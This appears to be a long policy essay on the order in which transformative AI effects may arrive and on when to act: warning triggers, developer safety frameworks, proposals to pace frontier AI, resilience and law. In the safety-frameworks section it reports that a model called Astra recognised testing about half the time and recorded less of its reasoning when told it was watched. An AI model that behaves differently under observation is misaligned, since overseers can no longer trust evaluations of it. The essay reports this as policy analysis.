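| Epistemics first | Tests of which AI tools deserve trust, defences against manipulation, and more ambitious plans for cooperation |

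A treaty to slow AI development would need different preparation on each path. In a silent explosion, negotiators would be working through today's institutions with perhaps a few weeks to act, so somebody would have to draft the treaty beforehand. In a turbocharged economy, voters who had lived through mass redundancies might demand a treaty, but the companies opposing it would be much richer. If epistemics came first, officials might have good forecasts of what would happen without a treaty and AI tools that helped them agree on terms, and a plan built around the committees of 2026 might be out of date.

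A reader of the newsletter version, Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, suggested another possible path, in which AI agents might soon negotiate, sign contracts and pay on people's behalf. That could make worthwhile deals easier to arrange, or it could leave people out of most economic activity, with no good way to punish agents that commit fraud.

### How well the premises hold

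AI has already changed how armies choose targets and how people find flaws in software, so it clearly can change important things before AGI. Some writers still expect no intermediate world worth planning for. *The future will be weirder than that*, an essay for animal advocates, says the only plausible futures are one in which AI progress slows down and one that superintelligence makes radically strange. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts a self-improvement loop within 2 to 10 years that will make any argument about what AI cannot do obsolete.

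Vaintrob and colleagues reply that technology rarely advances in large jumps, so systems that fall short of AGI should be capable enough to cause a lot of change. They also think people can adopt a tool quickly once it is good enough. ChatGPT, for example, reached a billion weekly users less than four years after launch, which would fit easily within a ten-year forecast but not a two-year one. Some tools don't need many users. A few journalists could consult an automated forecaster and pass on its results to millions of readers, as weather forecasters do with satellite data.

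The second premise is true of some preparations and not of others. Replacing hospital software that no longer gets updates is worthwhile on every path. Suppose a funder is choosing between a project like that, which is worth 5 units of benefit whatever happens, and preparation for a silent explosion, which is worth 10 if the explosion comes and 2 otherwise. If *p* is the probability of a silent explosion, the specialised project is better when

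10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 5

or when *p* is above 37.5%. Learning that *p* is 30% instead of 10% would change nothing, but learning that it is 50% would. Information about the order is therefore valuable when it could push someone across such a threshold.

Vaintrob and colleagues consider the objection that effort matters most in the silent case, because few other people would be working on the problem, the stakes would be extremely high, and the world would still be familiar enough to plan for. The same calculation shows how strong this objection is. If preparation for a silent explosion were worth 40 units instead of 10, it would be the better choice at any probability above about 8%. Even Ege Erdil's sceptical forecast of 20% before 2029 is above that.

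They answer that the other paths also offer extra influence, and that the measures proposed for the silent path often seem underwhelming. They call the second point a subjective judgement. It is the weakest part of their case, because better proposals could overturn it and because it does not address the size of the stakes. They also say that focusing on the silent path is not clearly wrong.

They give several reasons for the third premise. Only people alive before the early changes can shape them, while later people can work on later ones. The number of people paying attention to AI will probably grow, and AI may eventually do much of the research on later problems. The near future is also easier to predict, though this advantage can be small. The newsletter version quotes an enthusiast for hypertext, the linked text on which the web runs, who wrote in 1991 that it might take "a long time,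 perhaps never" to gain as many users as the telephone or television.

Influence also depends on who else is trying to shape the outcome. Some of the richest companies in the world are competing over how a billion people use chatbots, so a charity or a small government can do little to redirect them. It could do far more about a question that nobody profits from answering. Not all early questions are neglected, and the premise is most convincing for those that are.

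### Which path 2026 resembles

Late 2026 looks most like the start of the epistemics-first path if we judge by use, since more than a billion people ask AI models questions every week. But that path also requires AI to change what people trust and how groups make decisions, and there is much less evidence of this. The turbocharged economy has not arrived. American productivity is growing at about its long-run average, and the clearest job losses are among young workers in some occupations.

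Other facts fit the silent path. AI became much better at mathematics and at breaking into computer networks in a year when its effect on productivity was still hard to find, and the leading companies have stronger models they have not released. But by the autumn, AI had probably sped up AI research by less than a factor of two, which is not yet an explosion.

This evidence does not settle the question because the paths look alike at the beginning. We would see modest economic effects both just before a silent explosion and in the early years of a slow boom. Suppose someone thinks the two paths are equally likely, and that productivity like today's has a 90% chance of occurring on the silent path and a 70% chance on the economic one. Seeing it should raise their probability of the silent path only from 50% to 56%. Fast growth in several industries that do not build data centres would be far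 more informative, as would a measured jump in the speed of AI research.

AI's use in war and hacking does not fit any of the three paths well. Vaintrob and colleagues list cheap offensive tools and centralised control of armies among the possible early changes, but they describe no path that begins with them. The events of 2026 make such a path worth describing. Preparing for it would include repairing software faster and setting rules for checking targets, and a government that did these well would also be better prepared for the other paths.

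### Public knowledge and judgement

Vaintrob and colleagues think AI could transform how people reason before anything like superintelligence exists, and that if this goes well, it could help with every later problem. In *AI impacts on epistemics* (2026), Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe how it could go well or badly. AI could trace a claim to its origin, flag misleading language and give anyone a forecast as good as an expert's. It could also do unintended harm by filling the web with plausible errors on subjects that are hard to check, or by doing so much of people's thinking that they lose the ability to do it themselves. Governments and companies could use it for personalised propaganda, or for surveillance that makes people afraid to speak.

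The experimental evidence is encouraging but limited. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites a study in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months. Follow-up work suggested that the effect came mostly from the relevant facts. Another study it cites found that a model's persuasiveness rises with the logarithm of its size, so each tenfold increase in size adds only a fixed amount. The leading models in that study were slightly more persuasive than human writers. These experiments used models that are now old, and they cannot show what happens when people consult the same few models for years.

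Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar expect early conditions to reinforce themselves. The better people's tools for judging evidence are, the better they choose their next tools. AI adds another feedback loop, because companies train new models partly on text that earlier models wrote. In the past, deceiving people took effort and the public could adapt, which limited how bad things could get. AI reduces that effort and may change too fast for people to adapt. Their historical examples, the Scientific Revolution and cults, are suggestive at best, since many societies stayed between these extremes. The loop through training data is a better reason for concern, but companies can partly control it by choosing what they train on.

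Better tools could also go to the wrong people first. A commenter on Lizka Vaintrob's forum post said that an authoritarian government with early access to superior strategic insight could use it to entrench itself without misleading its citizens, and perhaps without anyone learning that the technology existed. Vaintrob agreed that who adopts the tools matters. Sourbut replied that checking whether a plan concentrates power is often easier than devising one, which favours defenders when plans are visible. That doesn't help in the commenter's case, where the plan is secret, and Sourbut conceded that obfuscation could reverse that advantage.

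Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) predicts that once AI automates research, anyone who devotes enough computing power will be able to build strong versions of these tools quickly. A fact-checking program that takes a team two years to write today might then take days. Work done now on public trust should keep its value longer. For example, an independent body that tests how truthful popular AI models are would still need years to build a track record.

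### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what would happen if early changes did not prepare society and events simply came faster. They expect AI to drive as much technological progress in under ten years as the world made from 1925 to 2025. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but when they wrote, the effective cognitive labour of AI models was growing more than twentyfold a year. If AI did research equal to 1% of the human total, growth at that rate would bring it to 20% after one year and to four times the human total after two.

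MacAskill and Moorhouse say that their conclusion does not depend on AI improving itself, and that it would hold even if companies stopped adding computing power and algorithms improved more slowly, provided AI could meaningfully substitute for human researchers. The weak point in their argument is the step from more research effort to faster progress. They accept that fields which depend on slow or expensive experiments would speed up less, so a decade might bring a century's worth of progress in mathematics but much less in medicine.

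To show why speed matters, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the last century happening in a decade. The Cuban missile crisis, which lasted 13 days, would take 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". People would think no faster, and elections and treaty talks would run on their usual schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

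People would have to make hard decisions in rapid succession. MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of "grand challenges" includes AI takeover, new weapons, seizures of power, the ownership of resources in space, the rights of AI systems that might be conscious, and technologies that could permanently lock in a government's or a religion's values. It also includes the opportunity to share enormous new wealth well.

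### What can wait for better AI

A sceptic could say that the only challenge that matters now is making sure superintelligent AI pursues the right goals, because an AI with the wrong goals will take over and make the other problems irrelevant, while one with the right goals can solve them for us. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. They think searching by hand for new drugs has limited value if AI will soon do it far better, and they see little point in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology, beyond having a few people who understand it.

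They reject it where a problem comes before the AI that could solve it. A group that seized power with moderately capable AI would control the later, wiser systems, so nobody could ask those systems to undo the coup. Finnveden, in *Project ideas*, writes more generally that it is unclear whether AI will be able to analyse such problems before it can cause them, and suggests speeding up its ability to analyse them.

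Deferral also fails where an opportunity closes early. The United States and China could agree now that whichever of them wins a race to superintelligence will share power with the other. Suppose a smaller state has a 20% chance of controlling everything and will otherwise get nothing. If it values a share of power at the square root of that share, a guaranteed fifth is worth 0.45 and the gamble only 0.20, so it should take the guarantee. Once it has won, it gains nothing by sharing. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit making such a promise credible would be very difficult.

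Space law is MacAskill and Moorhouse's clearest example of a closing window. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so industry elsewhere in the solar system could eventually dwarf industry on Earth. A country with a temporary lead in AI and robotics could claim the best sites and keep them after losing its lead, much as Russia kept most of the land it conquered between the 1500s and 1900. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected new space agreements by around 2027. The last major space treaty has been in force for nearly sixty years, so those agreements could still apply during an intelligence explosion.

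They suggest requiring United Nations approval before anyone claims resources in space, perhaps starting only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's, and requiring broad international consent for missions beyond the solar system. A state with an overwhelming lead could ignore such rules. The rules might still help, because other states would be more likely to act against an obvious violation while they were strong enough to stop it. A temporary ban is also safer than a permanent division of space, because a bad division could last, while a ban leaves the decision to people who will have better advice.

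The legal status of digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have experiences and interests of their own, is harder, because nobody knows how to tell whether a system is conscious. Companies have reasons to mislead the public in both directions, by selling AI companions that seem to have feelings and by training working systems to deny having any. Giving digital minds the same rights as humans would not work, because if every running copy had a vote, a company could outvote a city of a million people by starting two million copies.

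MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend research before legislation, along with a few minimal standards. For example, a system that may be sentient should be able to express its interests and refuse a task for good reason. Giving AI systems rights could make a hostile takeover less attractive to them, but it could also make one easier. Starting now matters because firms that come to own very large numbers of AI workers would resist rules they might have accepted earlier.

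### Speeding up the safer technology

Society can prepare for an expected order or try to change it. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. For example, he wanted defences against nanotechnology weapons to exist before the weapons themselves. He later applied this idea, known as differential technology development, to advanced AI.

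Sandberg explains in *Differential Technology Development* why order might matter even if people eventually invent everything they can. For instance, there was no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and if vaccines had come first, Europeans might not have brought catastrophic epidemics to the Americas. A protective technology can make a dangerous one safer (locks on nuclear weapons), defend against it from outside (seat belts in cars), or replace it.

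Governments and companies deliberately sped up the development of solar power as a replacement for fossil fuels. The price of a solar panel has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase, cut the price by almost 90%. Early panels were uncompetitive, and subsidies for them made cheap panels available sooner.

Encryption is an example of a defence developed early. Cryptographers created new standards because they foresaw that quantum computers would break the old ones. The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December 2026 do not affect the new standards, so preparing for one threat helped with another. But even these two companies had not finished switching to them, so inventing a defence early is of limited use if people are slow to adopt it.

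When many people act independently, speeding up a technology is also easier than stopping it. If each of 20 laboratories has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to release something dangerous, the chance that at least one does is 64%. The chance is the same that at least one of 20 funders backs a useful defence, if each has a 5% chance of doing so. Sandberg finds that bans have worked best when a technology needed large and visible facilities, few people wanted it or one authority controlled it. Software rarely meets any of these conditions.

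### Can anyone steer so finely?

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate the whole economy. They point to simultaneous inventions such as the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell's and Elisha Gray's lawyers filed papers on the same day in 1876. They also cite isolated civilisations that arrived at similar technologies, and America's failed efforts to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s.

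This evidence is stronger support for the claim that useful technologies eventually arrive than for the claim about their order. Two people inventing the telephone at once shows that it was possible in 1876, but not that it had to come before some other invention that was also nearly possible. Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay a technology, and they estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years after enough computing power existed for a model like it. A two-year shift could be enough for a defence to arrive before the threat it addresses.

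Drago's *Technocalvinism* gives counterexamples. The peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but did not use wheels for transport, and renewable energy became competitive because governments and investors supported it for years beforehand. Drago, who also runs an AI company, admits that steering technology is hard and expensive. Jan Kulveit adds that Barnett and colleagues treat humanity's current inability to coordinate as permanent.

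Predicting which technologies will help is a more serious difficulty. In the 1960s Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers used his work to build stealth aircraft. Sandberg expects steering to work best where a technology has a direct and obvious effect on one danger, and worst for general-purpose technologies, which have many effects, some good and some bad.

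Vaintrob and colleagues would like tools for judgement and cooperation to arrive before superintelligence, but AI is a general-purpose technology. Much the same models would power both, and training that improves a model's forecasts may also improve its hacking. Developers can separate abilities to some extent. For example, they have removed dangerous data from the training of protein models with little damage to the models' other abilities. They can also choose which products to build around a model. A government could plausibly get new encryption into its hospitals two years sooner, or pay for a trustworthy forecasting service that no company would build. It has much less chance of achieving the most ambitious goal, which is to make AI wise before it becomes powerful.

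## When to act: warning signs, lead times and slowing down

A government that wants better encryption in its hospitals or limits on superhuman AI has to choose when to start. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) explains why this choice is hard. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they do not yet know which of its effects will matter. By the time they know, they depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. He advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct later.

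The difficulty of deciding when to act depends on lead time, triggers and reversibility. *Lead time* is how long a response takes to prepare. A *trigger* is an observable event, agreed in advance, that sets off a policy or safeguard. *Reversibility* is how far people can undo a harm or a mistaken response.

| Change | Possible trigger | Lead time of the response | Reversibility of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
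| Fewer jobs for beginners | Payroll records show less hiring in exposed occupations | Months for benefits, years for training | Partial, since missed experience is hard to replace |
| AI that proposes military targets | An armed force starts using it | Weeks for rules on checking, years for a treaty | None for people killed by mistake |
| AI that breaks into networks | A model solves a hardened test network | Hours to install a repair, years to replace cryptography | High for repaired systems, none for stolen secrets |
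| AI that does AI research | AI's share of the work passes a set level | Probably years for a law | Low if rivals have sped up too |
| Superhuman AI | Perhaps none that everyone would accept | Years for methods of verification | Possibly none |

Waiting for a warning sign before acting works only if the response takes less time than the harm takes to arrive. Chan and colleagues estimate that AI progress would be ten times faster about 17 months after AI became able to do all AI research. If a legislature waited until AI could do all the research and then took two years to pass a law, the law would come about seven months after progress had reached that speed. The legislature could act earlier, when AI did half the research, but it would then be less sure that any acceleration was coming.

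### Matching action to evidence

Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI can do in tests, and labour policy on its observed effects on jobs and productivity. They would continue support for research and training whatever the forecasts, since such programmes take years to produce results and stopping and restarting them is wasteful.

Governments can use observed job losses to decide when a programme starts paying people, but they have to build it years earlier, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge. Retraining may also fail if AI suddenly automates much office work, because there may be no comparable jobs to retrain for.

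On security, Sarma and colleagues recommend planning for the shorter of the plausible timelines, because expertise in testing AI is useful even if the danger comes late, while being caught unprepared could be disastrous. But they warn that this argument can justify almost any precaution. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, reducing its probability by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10 billion, and so is the next reduction of the same size. Hasty rules also do harm that is easy to overlook. Large companies can handle the paperwork more easily than start-ups, and nobody can count the research projects that the rules deter.

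In 2024 RAND ran a series of exercises about the "day after" AGI. Sarma and colleagues report that participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had. That is a good reason to write plans around events that officials can observe, because a plan that starts "when AGI arrives" would leave them arguing about the definition when they should be acting.

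### Automatic triggers or regular reviews

Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should reconsider any plan that assumes slow progress if either an AI system finishes software projects of several weeks on its own or AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Claude "led" 26% of research at Anthropic in August 2026. If that share kept growing by about 25 percentage points every six months, it would pass half in early 2027. But Claude leads under a person's supervision, and officials could argue for months about whether that is substantial automation. They would do better to settle the question before the share reaches half.

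The RAND researchers do not want such events to trigger an automatic response. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to stay hard for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. Sarma and colleagues conclude that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that experts disagree about what it means when AI crosses them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee.

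The same history could support the opposite conclusion, since officials who are free to ignore a milestone usually do. American unemployment insurance already has an automatic trigger that adds weeks of benefits in states where unemployment rises far enough. It works because the figures are official and the extra weeks end when unemployment falls. An order to shut down a data centre has neither advantage. Automatic triggers therefore suit responses that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as extra testing or more frequent reports, while a costly response needs a review with a deadline.

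The European Union's AI Act uses computing power as a trigger. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the developer must then assess and reduce that risk. This rule is relatively easy to administer, but Sarma and colleagues call input thresholds crude, because the same computing power can produce very different abilities and companies can design around the limit. A fixed limit also catches fewer dangerous models as training becomes more efficient.

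Reviews also have to keep up with the technology. The *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large group of experts, came out in January 2025 and needed two updates that year. Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring many indicators at once and updating as evidence arrives, as financial traders do.

### Developers' safety frameworks

AI companies have their own triggers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework built on what Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, calls if-then commitments. The frameworks differ in detail, but they work in roughly this way:

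1. The company names a capability that could cause severe harm, such as hacking or automated AI research, and describes the level at which it would become dangerous.
2. It tests new models for that capability.
3. If a model reaches the level, the company adds safeguards, such as better protection against theft or limits on who may use the model.
4. If the safeguards are not good enough, the company is supposed to hold the model back until they are.

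OpenAI's Astra model went through these steps in 2026. After finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking, the company paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and test further, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026). The testers found that Astra recognized it was being tested about half the time and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. They told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Step 2 therefore gets less reliable as models improve, and a framework that requires action only when a danger is clear may not trigger a response when the tests are inconclusive.

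Competition weakens step 4. In 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as 80,000 Hours notes. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Defenders of such changes usually argue that a careful company that stops alone only lets a less careful one take the lead. Critics answer that a promise to pause is worth little if it lapses when rivals are racing, because that is when it would matter. The Center for AI Safety cited Anthropic's change in a November statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November.

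Karnofsky defends publishing unfinished frameworks. He argues that mature risk management could take decades to develop, so companies should try rough versions and fix the problems they find, as they do with products. He suggests that critics look less at rigour and more at how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the open questions. This is sensible advice for a new field, but the changes at OpenAI and Anthropic show that revision can loosen a framework as well as improve it. How often a company revises its framework is a poor measure unless somebody outside the company also records whether the changes tighten or loosen it.

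### Proposals to slow everyone down

If no company wants to slow down alone, one solution is to slow them all. In July 2026, well over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including co-founders and chief scientists, signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The letter did not specify when to use those tools. Dean Ball, who signed it, said that most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's", according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

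Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September with a plan described in Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. It begins with independent evaluators inside AI companies, continues with coordination among laboratories in democracies and ends with some agreement that includes China. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI expressed support. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

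On 30 November Amodei proposed five measures for American legislation, listed in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators would work inside the companies with "employee-like access". Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further. They might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor.

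In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports these ideas but doubts that they would constrain a company that wanted to evade them. Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and kept a separate one as its real policy. In practice, companies also limit evaluators' access to protect their intellectual property. A law would therefore have to say what evaluators may see and what happens when a company refuses.

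Amodei also announced steps Anthropic was taking on its own. It delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. It said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by then, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes models more capable.

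### How much time a delay buys

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, estimated that a six-week delay to one company's training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Such a small effect is plausible because the company's researchers can continue smaller experiments in the meantime and its rivals do not stop.

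A rule that applied to every new model would do more. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests Amodei's proposed wait in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI speeds up its own development. In that model, superintelligence arrived 126 days later with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day wait. The delay is longer than the wait, presumably because the wait applies again to each generation of models. It is still short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one.

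Amodei wrote in September that slowing progress by "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of a 60-day wait after every model delays progress by 2.1 days. At that ratio, a year's delay would need waits of almost six months. The waits would probably have to be longer, because the ratio is lower for 60 days than for 14. These results assume that AI strongly speeds up research. If the effect is weak, as Google DeepMind's data suggest, waiting would delay progress less, but there would be less acceleration to slow.

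Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because of competition. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, WSOC-TV reports, so a company with a three-month lead would give up half of it. He is considering the risk to Anthropic, whereas the AI Futures Project considers the benefit to the world, and a delay can hurt the company a lot while helping others very little. The delay may also set Anthropic back less than it seems. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing for the stock market listing. Nobody outside the company can check the original date or the new one, and Anthropic alone decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule.

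A rule for the whole industry needs something that outsiders can measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens, to which the model gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/N)

A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among five options. More capable models usually have lower perplexity, so companies could agree not to train below a set value until they can monitor AI better. Pachocki acknowledged that companies' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining.

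Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could cheat, for example by building an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would give almost no probability to any word containing a Z, so its perplexity would be very high and it would easily comply with the limit. They still think a limit would help as part of a larger agreement.

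### Would China overtake?

Amodei opposes a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American work. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese companies would also have to wait six more months to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change.

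Limiting the computing power that American companies use would reduce their lead more, though by less than one might expect. If each step in capability takes ten times as much computing as the last, a company that gave up half its chips would lose about 0.3 of a step (log₁₀ 2). ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate on its own without losing its lead, but this depends on China continuing to copy American models. If Chinese companies found their own route to faster research, they would not have to wait for those models.

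Lifland thinks such a lead is far too short. In his view, making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligent system. The AI Futures Project would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

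The project's *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a pause of a couple of years by both countries, with measures to detect cheating. In *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, Albergotti compares it to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed, but also notes that existing AI could support years of innovation and growth during a pause. This weakens the economic objection to pausing, because a country can keep using the models it has while it stops building stronger ones.

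### Institutions and resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think that people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects, so the most useful work is to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

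Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Enthusiasts say superintelligent AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask how regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe, for instance by allowing more testing by computer simulation. They accept that slowing change can give people time to shape a technology, but object when the aim becomes preserving the status quo, as they think it has in the resistance to self-driving cars.

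*Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. Examples include replacing unsupported hospital software and making sure a power company can still run its network by hand when its AI system fails. Preparing for AI failures is becoming urgent. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks.

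Collingridge's dilemma applies less to resilience, because building resilience requires less knowledge of which danger will come. A hospital that can restore its records from a backup is better protected against criminals, foreign states and its own faulty software. Resilience also works after a dangerous model has become public, when rules about release no longer help.

The AI as Normal Technology essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* explains why governments neglect resilience. Restricting a few AI companies is easier to justify than changing how thousands of hospitals, water companies and public offices work, and the American federal government is slow at ordinary policymaking. The essay predicts that governments that fail to invest in resilience will end up imposing harsher and less effective restrictions.

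People can agree that resilience is a goal while meaning different things by it. ITPro asked more than 50 experts for its article *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* and found that most defined the term by their own specialism, such as data backups or cybersecurity. A government that makes resilience its goal therefore needs measurable targets, such as how many hours a hospital can operate without its computers.

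The larger limitation of resilience is that it assumes society survives the shock and can learn from it. That is true of most cyberattacks and of the loss of many office jobs, but it would not be true of an irreversible seizure of power or a system that people could no longer switch off. Kapoor and colleagues and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about how likely such events are. A government that thinks they have even a few per cent chance of happening has reason to prepare both a slowdown and better defences, particularly as the two compete little for money. Better defences need technicians to replace old software, while a slowdown needs inspectors and diplomats.

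### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics think AI companies ask for rules to protect themselves from competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Albergotti (2025) judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe in the danger.

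A sincere proposal can still favour its author, so it is more useful to look at each rule. Mandatory audits and permanent evaluators cost a small company roughly as much as a large one, which favours incumbents. A wait that applies only to models much stronger than existing ones would mainly delay the leading companies, including Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they have followed the rules, and wants states to be free to pass stricter laws. A company that wanted protection from regulation would ask for the opposite. Lawmakers could reduce the advantage to incumbents by exempting small developers and paying for the audits of medium-sized ones.

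### Law and international agreements

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. American law has also been slow. California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but no federal law does. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would extend this approach nationwide and let the government order an emergency shutdown.

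In return, states would permanently lose the power to regulate in this area. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #179 Part 2* that only one official at the Commerce Department could enforce the law, so it would go unenforced if that official was not interested. The bill also doesn't specify how low companies must keep catastrophic risk. Another bill, from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams.

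International agreements are weaker still, and none binds the leading AI powers to limit development. On 9 November six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China and Google did not sign. Albergotti reports that China is promoting its own global AI cooperation organisation.

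Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted stronger terms, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research while people kept using today's AI. Verification is central to their plan because the two countries do not trust each other. Such a draft would be most useful in a silent intelligence explosion, when negotiators would have little time.

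The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries on 23 November to agree on a global framework for AI within a year. The states discussing autonomous weapons have given themselves two years to deal with one kind of weapon, so a framework covering all of AI by late 2027 would probably contain little more than shared definitions and a duty to report incidents. Agreeing on these would still shorten the lead time of a later treaty, which would need both.
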